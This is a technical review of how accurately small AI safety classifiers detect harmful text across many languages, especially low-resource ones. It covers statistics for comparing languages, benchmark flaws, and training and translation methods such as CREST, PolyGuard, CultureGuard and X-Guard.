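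The classifier's F1 on the hateful class was higher in Hindi (78.5) than in Polish (76.1). But it also flagged 60% of positive statements about protected groups in Hindi, compared with 26% in Polish. It seems to have treated the mention of a group as a sign of hate, more so in some languages than in others.

Most of the test's cases come from templates and average fewer than nine words, so a good result wouldn't prove that a classifier can handle real posts. The cases also differ somewhat between languages, and all ten languages have far more text available than Ewe or Burmese.

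### Romanized spelling, dialects and mixed languages

The Arabic cases include hate speech in Arabizi, which spells Arabic with Latin letters and numerals. The classifier recognized 60.9% of it, compared with 85.6% of hate speech in alternative Arabic-script spellings. The Hindi cases are all in Latin letters.

Sabadin and colleagues, who run or advise a company that makes moderation tools, tested Qwen3Guard on two parts of Multilingual HateCheck and its English predecessor. One part has harmless statements that resemble hate speech, and the other has hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table gives the false alarm rate, then the miss rate.

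| Language | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| English | 41% / 15% | 26% / 9% |
| German | 50% / 33% | 31% / 16% |
| Arabic | 43% / 50% | 29% / 63% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 23% / 72% | 20% / 77% |

Both versions had their lowest false-alarm rates in Hindi, so that measure alone would make Hindi look like their best language. The larger version had a wider gap in miss rates between English and Hindi or Arabic, unlike in most of the size comparisons above. Qwen3Guard is designed for chatbot prompts rather than hate speech, which may partly explain its high error rates. The test has no Hindi in its usual script, so it cannot show how much of the problem comes from the spelling.

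*HateCheckHIn* (2022) adds six functions for multilingual text to a set of Hindi tests, and every model it tested did very poorly on them. A test in standard written Hindi would miss these failures. Dialect can also matter. Mustafa and Wu cite research in which language models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often when the prompts were colloquial.

### One threshold for every language

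A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often messages are harmful, so about 90% of the messages it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Calibration can differ between languages. Sabadin and colleagues also tested a toxicity classifier built on the 550-million-parameter XLM-R. It typically gave harmless statements a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 in both languages, it missed more hateful statements in French (54%, compared with 25% in Portuguese) and flagged more harmless ones in Portuguese (58%, compared with 42% in French).

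Separate thresholds would bring those error rates closer together but would not make the classifier good in either language. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random hateful statement above a random harmless one, was 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The models that Du and colleagues tested rank answers much better, but they have the same problem with thresholds. Du and colleagues chose a confidence threshold for each model at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. In Tamil, only 90% were correct, so the error rate doubled. They then used labelled items in each language to set new thresholds. Average accuracy on other items was 93.7% with 50 labelled items per language, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500, so a few hundred were enough to get close to 95%.

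With the new thresholds, an operator aiming for 95% accuracy could accept only 60% of the models' answers in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. The operator would have to send the rest to a person or a better model.

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao (2026) found a similar problem in three companies' classification services. Yao sent them 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages and accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. Even among requests that a service classified correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. More answers still passed in English when Yao set a separate threshold for each language with the same target error rate.

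Another common correction is temperature scaling. If σ is again the logistic function and z is a classifier's raw output, the corrected score is:

p = σ(z / T)

Developers choose the temperature T using labelled examples. A value above 1 moves all scores closer to 0.5, which lowers the classifier's stated confidence. But dividing z by T doesn't change its sign, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdicts as before. Temperature scaling also keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot help a classifier that ranks harmless messages above harmful ones.

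### Averages and the worst language

A classifier's average score can rise without any improvement in the worst-served language. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, Qwen3Guard's average AUC over 11 languages rises from 0.63 for the 0.6-billion-parameter version to 0.77 for the 8-billion one, but both versions score 0.54 in romanized Hindi. Similarly, the small PolyGuard's area under the precision-recall curve averages 75.8 across the seven Southeast Asian languages, which hides that it does no better than guessing in Burmese.

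Reporting the worst language's result solves this, but some language will come last by chance even if the classifier is equally accurate in all of them. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a classifier with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. The measured gap between the best and worst languages averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 items per language, and still averaged 3.3 points with 800.

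Researchers can check whether a gap could be due to chance by shuffling the results. They pool the correct and incorrect verdicts from all languages, reassign them at random so that each language keeps its number of items, and measure the new gap. Repeating this thousands of times shows how wide a gap to expect if the classifier worked equally well in every language.

If many items come from one template, researchers have to shuffle whole templates, because a classifier that gets one version wrong will probably get the others wrong too. The hateful statements in the Qwen3Guard test came from only about 20 templates per language, so chance would produce a miss-rate gap of about 23 points. The small version's actual gap was 57 points, too large to be due to chance. Its false-alarm gap, excluding Hindi, was 9.9 points, smaller than the 11.6 expected by chance.

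### How many items are enough?

For an error rate p measured on n independent items, the 95% margin is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

UbuntuGuard's 44% error rate in Nyanja is based on 39 items. For a single model, the margin of error would be 16 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 60%. That range includes both the models' 32% average in Zulu and the 50% expected from guessing. Averaging over several models reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but they all judged the same 39 items.

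Comparing two languages takes more items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about this many harmful items in each language:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For miss rates of 10% and 15%, this gives about 680 items per language. Sabadin and colleagues recommend about 800 to find one language in ten that is five points worse than the rest, and about 200 if it is ten points worse. Weaker classifiers need larger tests. Telling a miss rate of 30% from one of 35% takes nearly 1,400 items per language.

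Using the same prompts in both languages can reduce the number needed to detect a gap, because only prompts with different verdicts affect the comparison. Suppose a classifier misses 8% of prompts only in Hausa and 3% only in English, a five-point gap. About 340 pairs would then be enough to detect it. The translated part of the Southeast Asian benchmark just meets this standard, with 349 harmful prompts. A test with only unpaired native prompts would need about twice as many.

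### Weak labels and weak judges

Many researchers use a language model to label test items or grade answers, but the model may be less accurate in the language being tested. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), labels for answers in lower-resource languages matched the labels for their English translations only 72% to 95% of the time. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports that translating answers back into English barely changed its average results, but the correlation between individual scores before and after translation was only about 0.8. Average results can therefore look reliable even when many individual labels are unreliable.

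*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* used the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to grade answers in Yoruba and four other low-resource languages. In the Southeast Asian test, the same classifier missed 90% of harmful prompts in Burmese. A grader that is weaker in a language makes the guarded model seem safer in that language. For example, if the grader catches only 40% of unsafe answers in Yoruba, a true unsafe-answer rate of 20% will look like 8%.

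Human labels can also mislead. Native speakers labelled 55% of the harmless French statements in the Qwen3Guard test as hateful. Röttger and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to annotators not following the guidelines. In a hate speech competition described by Mustafa and Wu, the best system had an F1 of 0.85 in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, and 0.81 in English. But the Bodo posts were easier to classify, and annotators agreed about them much more often than about the English posts. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that the system understood Bodo better than English.

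*MrGuard* (2025) measures the share of translated prompts that get the same verdict as their English originals. This measure needs no labels, so it can help where few qualified annotators speak a language, but a classifier that passed every prompt in every language would get a perfect score.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and 10 general language benchmarks in the September 2026 issue of the Journal of Online Trust and Safety. They scored each from 0 to 2 on nine design features, such as whether native speakers wrote the data. Of the safety benchmarks, 18 scored 0 for dialects and mixed languages, and 7 scored 0 for measuring false alarms or excessive refusals. Only 7 of the safety benchmarks focused mainly on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the general ones.

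The review also criticizes benchmarks for hiding differences between languages behind averages, but its own scores don't really support this. All seven safety benchmarks that scored zero for reporting results by language cover only one language, and all but one of the others got full marks. Classifier developers seem more at fault. The Qwen Team, for example, published only one average for 30 languages.

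The scores are approximate. When the second author independently scored 12 of the benchmarks, the two authors gave the same score only 51% of the time. They disagreed especially often about native data and dialects. They then wrote clearer definitions and applied them to all the benchmarks. A high total also doesn't guarantee correct labels. RabakBench shares the top total of 14 out of 18, but the instructions for its labelling models contradicted local annotators on at least one phrase.

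### A minimum protocol

An operator or auditor who wants to compare languages should do at least the following:

- **Report both errors for each language.** Give the miss rate and false alarm rate at the threshold actually in use, with the number of items and a 95% interval for each. The Wilson interval is a good choice because it also works when a classifier makes no mistakes. If a classifier misses none of 75 harmful prompts, for instance, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%.
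- **Report a measure that does not depend on the threshold.** AUC shows whether a new threshold could help or the language needs a better classifier.
- **Name the worst-served language.** Give its error rates, along with the gap between the best and worst languages that chance alone would produce.
- **Use enough items.** To find a five-point difference in miss rates, test about 800 harmful items in each language if the usual miss rate is near 10%. The same difference in false alarms needs about 800 harmless items. Many variations on a few templates do not count as independent items.
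- **Keep calibration data separate.** Set each language's threshold on another 200 to 500 labelled items. If 200 of them are harmless and the target false alarm rate is 5%, the true rate could still be about 3 points higher or lower.
- **Test the ways people actually write.** Report results for romanized spelling, major dialects and mixed languages separately wherever they are common. Each needs its own full set of items to show a five-point difference.

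Native speakers who know the country should write at least half of the items, with an English version of each and a harmless counterpart for each harmful one. The rest can be translations of existing English prompts, which make results easier to compare with other tests. A second native speaker should check that each harmful prompt is still harmful after translation. Three other native speakers should label every item without seeing the intended label, and the operator should publish their disagreements. The final label should not come from a language model.

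A test with 800 harmful and 800 harmless items would need 4,800 labels per language. At one label a minute, that would take 80 hours and cost $1,440 at the $18 an hour that Tasawong and colleagues paid. Writing and checking the items would cost more, but the main obstacle may be finding qualified annotators. Tasawong and colleagues could not find any for Laos, Cambodia, Brunei or East Timor. If an operator cannot find them either, it should list the language as untested, not supported.

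## Which training methods narrow the gap?

Developers who have to keep a classifier small can still change its training examples. Nearly all labelled safety data is in English, so most training methods start with English examples and differ in how they adapt them to other languages. The cheapest approach is to translate the examples into a few well-chosen languages and rely on cross-lingual transfer for the rest.

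### Training on 13 languages to cover 100

Bansal and Mishra took this approach with CREST, which needs no labelled data in the low-resource languages it is meant to cover. XLM-R, its base encoder, represents related languages in similar ways, so a classifier that learns to recognize threats in Hindi should also recognize many of them in Marathi. Bansal and Mishra chose and used their training languages as follows:

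1. They translated the prompts of MultiJail into the 100 languages that XLM-R covers.
2. They ran each translation through XLM-R and averaged the numbers for its tokens, which gave one list of numbers per prompt.
3. They averaged these lists over all the prompts in a language, so that each language became a single point.
4. They sorted the 100 points into eight groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest group center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
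5. They picked one to three languages from each group, 13 in all: English, German, Spanish, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino.
6. They translated Aegis 2.0, a set of about 30,000 human-labelled English examples, into the other 12 languages and fine-tuned XLM-R on all 13 versions.

Some of the groups are easy to explain, such as one made up of 16 South Asian languages. But the group represented by Swahili also contains Hausa, Xhosa, Oromo, Somali, Amharic and Malagasy, which belong to three unrelated families. XLM-R was trained on little text in most of these languages, so their points may lie close together because the encoder represents them all poorly. If so, there is less reason to expect training on Swahili to help speakers of Oromo.

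### Does skill in one language carry over?

To test transfer within a group, Bansal and Mishra trained separate classifiers on single South Asian languages. On Sindhi tests, the classifier trained on Sindhi had an average F1 of 85.6, and the one trained on Hindi had 86.1. On Assamese tests, the classifier trained on Assamese had 84.7, and the one trained on Hindi had 83.9. Training on the test language instead of Hindi therefore made almost no difference.

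The source language mattered more when one classifier had to cover the whole group. Across 15 South Asian languages, the Hindi classifier averaged 85.6, a Kannada one 84.8 and the Sindhi one 78.0. The Sindhi classifier did well in Sindhi, so it had learned the task, but it transferred less well to the other languages.

The Sindhi result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Sindhi training examples and test were both machine-translated from English. It suggests that adding translated Sindhi examples to translated Hindi ones helps little, but it doesn't show how much examples written by Sindhi speakers would help.

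The benefit of the grouping is also unclear. In six South Asian languages, a classifier trained on Hindi averaged 86.3, while one trained on Chinese averaged 82.7. But in six languages from the East and Southeast Asian group, the Chinese classifier led by less than a point (85.8 against 85.1). Bansal and Mishra report no comparison with 13 randomly chosen languages or with English alone, which would show whether the clustering was worth the effort.

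Other experiments suggest that training on a few different languages brings much of the benefit of training on many. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, trained an 8-billion-parameter classifier on growing sets of languages and tested it on prompts in 17 languages. Its average F1 was 79.1 with English and Hindi, 84.3 with Arabic and Japanese added, and 85.3 with twelve languages.

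*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters. Adding French examples to the English training data raised F1 on a translated moderation test by 7.4 points in Spanish and 12.9 in German, though the classifier had trained on neither language. However, all the languages in these two experiments are well resourced.

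Of the seven Southeast Asian languages in that test, the small PolyGuard's training data includes only Thai. It did about as well in Vietnamese and Indonesian as in Thai, but it failed in Burmese. Transfer to a new language seems to depend heavily on how well the base model already handles that language. A developer can probably do without labelled Vietnamese data, but may still need labelled Burmese data.

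### CREST's miss rates

In 11 low-resource languages that CREST had not trained on, its average F1 is close to its English score, as reported above. But in four of the six tests behind this average, Bansal and Mishra marked every prompt as harmful. On such tests, F1 depends only on recall, and the formula from the previous section can be turned around:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

On HarmBench, for example, the 279-million-parameter version has an F1 of 0.809 in English. Its recall is 0.809 / 1.191, or 68%, so it misses 32% of the prompts. The table gives miss rates calculated this way for HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of harmful requests.

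| Language | HarmBench, 279 million | HarmBench, 560 million | StrongREJECT, 279 million | StrongREJECT, 560 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32% | 23% | 4% | 7% |
| Thai | 45% | 23% | 16% | 8% |
| Hausa | 33% | 20% | 24% | 16% |
| Javanese | 16% | 18% | 4% | 4% |

On HarmBench, the larger version eliminates the gap between English and Thai. But on StrongREJECT, the smaller version misses about seven times as many harmful requests in Hausa as in English, and the larger one still misses more than twice as many. An average gap of about two F1 points does not show how large the difference in Hausa is. Size may not be the only reason the larger version does better in Thai and Hausa, because Bansal and Mishra set it to train for up to four passes over the data and the smaller one for two.

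CREST's miss rates in Javanese may be low because it flags Javanese text more readily than English text. They probably don't reflect a better understanding of Javanese, since both versions score 3 to 4 points lower in Javanese than in English on the Aegis test, which also contains safe prompts.

Bansal and Mishra do not report false alarm rates, but another of their tests suggests they are high. JBB-Behaviors has as many harmless requests as harmful ones, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67. The smaller CREST scores 70 in English, 67 in Pashto and Sinhala, 66 in Hausa and 62 in Thai. The larger version scores 78 in English and between 69 and 78 in the low-resource languages.

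A program that flagged every prompt would score perfectly on the four tests that contain only harmful prompts. If at least 35% of the Aegis prompts are harmful, its average over all six tests would be higher than that of either version of CREST in any language compared. The averages therefore cannot show that CREST protects speakers of these languages well.

The evidence on mixing training languages has the same problem. Bansal and Mishra found that a classifier trained on both Hindi and Chinese scored higher on average than one trained on either alone. In each language group, it did better than the classifier trained on that group's own language on all four tests with only harmful prompts, but worse on both tests that include safe prompts. Adding the second language may have made the classifier flag more prompts without making it better at recognizing harm.

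All the tests in the low-resource languages are machine translations. Bansal and Mishra also removed prompts longer than 512 tokens. The results therefore exclude messages that a classifier with this limit would have to cut off, such as long ones in languages whose words are split into many tokens.

CREST did worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of harmful questions about particular cultures that was not produced by translation. The smaller version had an F1 of 69.4 and missed 47% of the questions, while the larger had an F1 of only 56.8 and missed 60%. Bansal and Mishra take this as a sign that translated data has limits. But an English-only classifier they tested scored 67.4 on the same questions, so the questions are probably in English. If so, the result mostly reflects unfamiliar harms and is weak evidence about how CREST handles low-resource languages.

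The best evidence that CREST transfers across languages comes from IndicSafe, a South Asian dataset with both safe and harmful prompts. The larger CREST model scored 81.8 in South Asian languages and 84.9 on the same material in English. The smaller model's gap was also about 3 points.

### Translating into more languages

Kumar and colleagues relied less on transfer when they built PolyGuard. They translated WildGuardMix, an English dataset, into 16 languages to get 1.47 million examples, and added 0.43 million from real conversations between people and chatbots. They used language models to sort the English examples into categories of harm and copied the labels to the translations. GPT-4o labelled the real conversations.

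This method depends on good translators. Kumar and colleagues tried two open translation models on 1,725 Hindi prompts. GPT-4o rated 1,470 of one model's translations as entirely correct, but only 7 from the other, which does not support Hindi. Many low-resource languages may lack both a good translator and a reliable judge, and Kumar and colleagues say PolyGuard doesn't extend to such languages because good multilingual models are lacking. *PL-Guard* (2025), a paper on safety in Polish, also notes PolyGuard's heavy reliance on machine translation.

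Copying labels from English texts to their translations seems to have been fairly safe in these 17 languages. When Kumar and colleagues asked people to label 50 items per language in both English and translation, the majority label was nearly always the same for both versions. The annotators agreed with one another much less often, so many of the labels were open to dispute even in English.

Adding the real conversations to the translations made little difference to the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Its average F1 on a group of multilingual tests rose from 70.0 to 70.4. On another collection of harmful text, the share of items it caught rose from 75% to 79%, but that test didn't measure false alarms.

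Removing bad translations did not reliably help either. It made the 7-billion-parameter version worse on most tests but improved an 8-billion-parameter version built on a different base model. The filter was also unreliable, as it missed 27% of bad translations, and 30% of the translations it labelled bad were not bad.

Developers also need to translate harmless examples along with the harmful ones, as the false alarms of HaloGuard's early version showed.

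### Generating examples that the classifier gets wrong

Deng, Yang and colleagues used generated examples to even out their training data. They started with about 2.06 million existing examples, of which 81% were in English and the rest in French, Spanish and German. They then trained two models against each other: DuoGuard, a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters, and a generator with 8 billion. Each round has four steps:

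1. The generator takes a labelled example and writes eight new messages in a chosen language that should have the same label.
2. The classifier labels the new messages.
3. The developers add the messages that the classifier got wrong to the training data and train it again from scratch.
4. They train the generator to prefer the messages that the classifier got wrong over those it got right.

The classifier tries to minimize the following quantity, and the generator tries to maximize it:

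average of [−log p(y | x)] − β × D

p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the intended label y of a generated message x. The first term is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9 and about 1.6 when it is 0.2, so the generator scores higher by writing messages that the classifier gets wrong. D measures how far the generator has moved from its original version, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Without the second term, the generator could end up writing nonsense.

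Deng and colleagues prove that repeated rounds lead to an equilibrium in which neither model can do better by changing on its own. They assume that each model finds its best response over all possible messages, but training on a limited sample can only approximate this.

The procedure also assumes that a generated message keeps the label of the original. If the generator turns a threat into a harmless sentence and the classifier correctly passes it, the procedure counts this as a mistake and rewards the generator. Deng and colleagues filter the generated data, which should remove some of these errors. The errors would probably be more common in a language that the generator writes badly, such as Hausa, but Deng and colleagues worked only with four well-resourced languages.

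In DuoGuard's first round, only 13% of the generated examples were in English. After training, its average F1 over six tests was 74.9 in English and 71.9 in German. The gap is only 3 points because German scored 12 points higher than English on one test, XSafety. On the other five, German was 6 points lower on average.

PolyGuard's small version is a useful comparison for DuoGuard because both use the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as their base model and started from about two million examples. Kumar and colleagues tested both classifiers on the same data, with the following F1 scores.

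| Test | DuoGuard: English | DuoGuard: other languages | PolyGuard: English | PolyGuard: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 91.8 | 50.5 | 92.3 | 71.6 |
| MultiJail | 89.2 | 41.8 | 94.4 | 73.6 |
| Aegis, translated | 83.4 | 59.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation, translated | 70.9 | 49.4 | 69.3 | 63.0 |

The two classifiers score within about 5 points of each other in English, but PolyGuard scores 14 to 32 points higher in the other languages. This is probably mainly because PolyGuard was trained on 17 languages and DuoGuard on four. In Bansal and Mishra's tests, DuoGuard scored between 74 and 77 in French, Spanish and German, but only 67 in Portuguese and 61 in Italian. The generated examples do not seem to have helped enough even in closely related languages, so a developer would have to generate examples in every language the classifier needs to cover.

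This seems to conflict with the CultureGuard experiment, in which training on four languages worked almost as well as training on twelve. Two differences could explain the conflict. CultureGuard's four languages were English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which differ much more from one another than DuoGuard's four European languages, and CultureGuard has 16 times as many parameters as DuoGuard. The available tests don't show which difference matters more. If the main explanation is size, developers of small classifiers will need to train on more languages.

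### Adapting prompts to a culture before translation

A translated prompt still refers to American holidays, politicians and minorities. For CultureGuard, Joshi, Paul and colleagues therefore had a language model pick out the English examples tied to a culture. A second model rewrote these, still in English, for each target culture. In the version for India, a request for a joke about Jews became a request for a joke about Sikhs. Four models then voted on whether the new text was harmful, and Google Translate translated it. The dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages, and no person had to label the adapted ones.

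The method changes the people and places in an example but not what counts as harmful. Joshi, Paul and colleagues kept an adapted example only if most of the four models gave it the same label as the original. This filter would remove a remark that is harmless in America but a grave insult in India, although a classifier needs such examples to learn local standards. The researchers acknowledge that the fixed list of harms may miss some culture-specific ones. They also found that the rewriting model sometimes changed little or nothing.

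The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter classifier's average F1 over eight sets of tests changed as they added each step.

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Earlier English-only classifier with the same base model | 64.2 |
| Translated examples | 81.7 |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.8 |
| With added jailbreak examples | 83.1 |
| With stricter quality filtering | 84.2 |

Translation accounts for 17.5 of the 20 points gained, and cultural adaptation for only 1.1. About four fifths of the gain from cultural adaptation came from prompts in PolyGuardPrompts and XSafety, two general safety tests that don't focus on culture. The gain was 0.7 on prompts from CultureGuard's own test set. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and the results don't show that the classifier learned to recognize local harms.

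One of the filtering steps used by Joshi, Paul and colleagues could be useful to other developers. They translated each example back into English, had an English classifier label it, and dropped the example if this label differed from the original's. The check doesn't require a classifier that works in the target language, but it does require a translator that works both to and from that language.

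CultureGuard's nine training languages are all well resourced, and neither it nor PolyGuard did well in UbuntuGuard's African languages.

### A classifier for one region

*IndicGuard* covers a single region in more depth. It uses Google Translate to translate parts of CultureGuard's data, including examples adapted to India, into ten Indian languages, giving about 25,000 training examples per language. It fine-tunes a model with 4 billion parameters on two modest graphics chips, so many universities could afford to do the same. The model is still several times larger than a small classifier.

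On prompts from its own test set, IndicGuard's F1 was 89.1 in English and averaged 87.9 in the ten Indian languages, a gap of 1.2 points. For chatbots' answers, the gap was 1.0. These scores average over the safe and harmful classes, so a program that flagged everything would do badly. On the same prompts, CultureGuard scored 86.0 in English and averaged 81.4 in the ten languages, a gap of 4.5 points. CultureGuard had trained on only one of the ten, Hindi, so IndicGuard's advantage suggests that training on more of the region's languages helps. However, the same translation process produced both the test set and IndicGuard's training data, which probably favors IndicGuard.

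IndicGuard performed worse in six languages it was not trained on. Its F1 on prompts was 83.9 in Nepali, 82.9 in Assamese, 80.6 in Maithili, 79.1 in Sanskrit, 76.9 in Dogri and 75.3 in Konkani. The paper describes the loss as marginal, at about 4% to 8%, but Konkani's score is more than 12 points below the average of the ten trained languages. Bansal and Mishra found almost no loss when they used Hindi in place of Assamese or Sindhi, so the two papers give different impressions of how well transfer works in the region. Konkani and Dogri may also be harder for the base model. Measuring how much of the gap labelled data would close would require training a version on those two languages.

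The paper also reports that IndicGuard raised no false alarms on XSTest, an English test that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that look dangerous. This result is almost certainly a mistake. The reported accuracy is 100% on safe prompts, 58.57% on unsafe ones and 58.67% overall, which is possible only if nearly every prompt was counted as unsafe. All three figures fit a count of one safe prompt and 449 unsafe ones, of which IndicGuard flagged 263.

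The standard XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. If IndicGuard was tested on that version, at least 63 of the flagged prompts were safe, a false alarm rate of at least 25%.

In other languages, a small classifier may not come this close to its English performance as easily. The small encoder from *AfriGuard* still did better in English, even though its training data included African languages.

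### How far do a few hundred native examples go?

Native speakers can supply what translation leaves out, such as local slurs and the spellings people use. The best-known study of how many examples this takes predates current safety classifiers. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned hate speech classifiers in five languages other than English. They found that a small amount of target-language data was enough for strong performance, and that each further batch helped much less than the one before. Training on English data first could replace some of the target-language examples and helped the classifiers handle new kinds of text.

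Native examples made even less difference in a newer experiment. *PolyRoute* (2026) is a twelve-language benchmark for routing, which means deciding how software should handle a request. A multilingual encoder's accuracy was 77.3% before fine-tuning on it and 93.8% after fine-tuning without any of the examples set aside as native. Accuracy rose to 94.7% with 241 native examples, stayed there with 483 and reached 96.6% with 967. None of these later steps was statistically significant.

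Safety classifiers may need native examples more than this result suggests. A request to book a flight means the same thing in most countries, so a model can learn to route it from translated examples. But whether a remark about caste or a royal family is harmful depends on the place, and translated English data may contain no such remarks. Native examples are therefore likely to help most with local harms, which are also the hardest to measure with translated tests.

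The cost per language is modest. At the rates used in the previous section, three labels for each of 500 messages would take 25 hours and cost $450, not counting collecting the messages. Generating data with a large model can cost less. *Kakugo* (Devine, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) did this for 54 low-resource languages and trained a small general-purpose model for each, at a total cost of under $50 per language. The models improved on general language tasks, but they were not trained as safety classifiers. Native speakers are still needed for languages that the large model writes badly or whose insults it doesn't recognize.

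### Comparing the methods

| Method | Example | Labelled data | Training languages | Evidence in low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a few languages | CREST, 279 and 560 million | 30,000 English examples, translated | 13 | 11 languages, on translated tests that mostly contain only harmful prompts |
| Large translated dataset | PolyGuard, 0.5 and 7 billion | 1.91 million, mostly translated | 17 | small version fails in Burmese, which it didn't train on |
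| Generated examples | DuoGuard, 0.5 billion | 2.06 million existing examples, plus generated ones | 4 | none from its developers |
| Cultural adaptation | CultureGuard, 8 billion | 386,661, mostly adapted or translated | 9 | no better than flagging everything in African languages |
| Regional classifier | IndicGuard, 4 billion | 25,000 per language, translated | 11 | lower scores in languages it didn't train on, in its own test |
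| Native examples | hate speech classifiers | a small set per language | 5 tested | not yet shown for small safety classifiers |

The evidence is strongest for training on translated data. CultureGuard's largest gain came with translation, and comparing PolyGuard with DuoGuard suggests that a small model also benefits when the translations cover many languages. This method needs no new human labels, but it works only where good translation is available and the base model performs reasonably well in the language. Speakers of Vietnamese or Marathi are therefore more likely to benefit than speakers of Oromo or Burmese.

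CREST's method takes the fewest resources to add a language, and IndicSafe gives some reason to think it works in South Asia. But Bansal and Mishra list 100 languages and report separate results for the finished classifier in far fewer. Of the six languages grouped with Swahili, they report results only for Hausa. An operator should not treat Oromo as supported just because it appears on the list.

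None of these papers compares the methods fairly, which would require applying each one to the same small base model and measuring both error rates on prompts written by native speakers. An operator who can pay for only a few hundred native examples in Hausa should probably use them first to test a classifier trained on translations. If changing the threshold doesn't fix the classifier's mistakes, the operator should use the next batch of examples for training or switch to a base model that handles Hausa better.

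## Can a small classifier borrow language skill from a larger model?

The training methods above are meant to build language skill into the small classifier itself, but an operator can also borrow that skill from another model. The small classifier can judge an English translation of the message, use a larger model's numerical representation of the message as input, or send messages to a larger model when its own result is uncertain. How well the system works in Hausa or Burmese then depends partly on the other model.

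### Translating into English first

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a system in which a language detector sends English text straight to a classifier and all other text to a translator, which passes an English version to the same classifier. The translator has about 0.7 billion parameters and the classifier has 3 billion, so the whole system is much larger than a small classifier. However, a developer could put a small English classifier behind the same translator.

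Upadhayay and Behzadan built the translator from mBART-50, an open model that covers about 50 languages. They suspected that such models had seen little harmful text, so they fine-tuned this one on machine-translated chatbot answers, many of them harmful, in 132 languages. They tested the whole system on 500 chatbot answers, in English and in translation. It missed 4% of the harmful answers in English and 35% in the other languages, and it flagged 1% of the safe answers in English and 23% in the other languages.

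| Language | Accuracy | Covered by the original mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 85.0% | yes |
| Sinhala | 78.1% | yes |
| Burmese | 76.9% | yes |
| Swahili | 72.4% | yes |
| Spanish | 70.8% | yes |
| French | 70.4% | yes |
| Amharic | 65.7% | no |
| Yoruba | 59.2% | no |
| Hausa | 57.9% | no |
| Yiddish | 50.6% | no |

About 55% of the answers are harmful, so a program that flagged everything would do almost as well as X-Guard in Hausa and better in Yiddish. X-Guard uses the same classifier for every language, so the differences between languages come from the translations. It does better in Burmese than in French, which would be very surprising for a classifier that read the original text. On the same test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which needs no translator, scored 87.2% in French and 72.8% in Hindi. An operator should therefore use translation only for languages where a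 test shows that it helps.

If each translation either fully preserved or completely lost the meaning that shows whether the original was harmful, X-Guard's average error rates would fit a translator that lost that meaning in about 56% of cases and a classifier that flagged 40% of those texts regardless of what the original said. This is a rough estimate, because real translations often lose only part of the meaning.

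One example in the paper is a Maithili message about burning down local government offices. The mistranslation mentioned the Gaza Strip, the relocation of a family's office and damage to a building's foundations. The classifier still flagged it because of the damage, but a slightly different mistranslation could have removed the mention of damage too.

Softened translations are harder to notice because they read well. For *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini translate comments from Singaporean forums into Malay and Tamil as training data. The translations made their classifier worse, and after reading some of them, they suspected that GPT-4o mini had lost the toxicity or misunderstood the context. If a translator turns a slur into a neutral word for the same group, even a perfect English classifier will mark the message as safe.

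A better translator can help a lot with ordinary requests. Yao used GPT-5.4 mini to translate requests that native speakers had written in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. Three companies' classification services identified what the user wanted in 70% to 84% of the original requests and 89% to 92% of the translations. In a separate test in 50 languages, translation also nearly closed the gap between English and the other languages in how often correct answers passed a confidence threshold of 0.9. But these were requests such as asking for the time, where a change of tone rarely matters, whereas a translator may soften the words that make a message insulting.

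Translation also adds a delay that English speakers don't have. The translator has to write the whole message in English, one token at a time, before the classifier can start. X-Guard's classifier then writes several sentences of reasoning before its label. A 30-token message could take about 30 steps for the translation and 100 for the reasoning, while an encoder needs a single pass.

Even at 4 bits per parameter, X-Guard would take up about 1.9 gigabytes, more than four times as much as Meta's compressed phone classifier. Pairing X-Guard's translator with a small English encoder would be more practical on a phone. A hosted translator such as GPT-5.4 mini takes up no space on the phone, but using it requires sending the user's private messages to a server.

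### A classifier on top of embeddings

Tan and colleagues' classifier, LionGuard 2, gets its language skill from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. This embedding model represents each message as 3,072 numbers, which LionGuard 2 classifies with a 3.2-megabyte network of only 0.85 million parameters. The Singapore government uses LionGuard 2 to check text in its AI applications.

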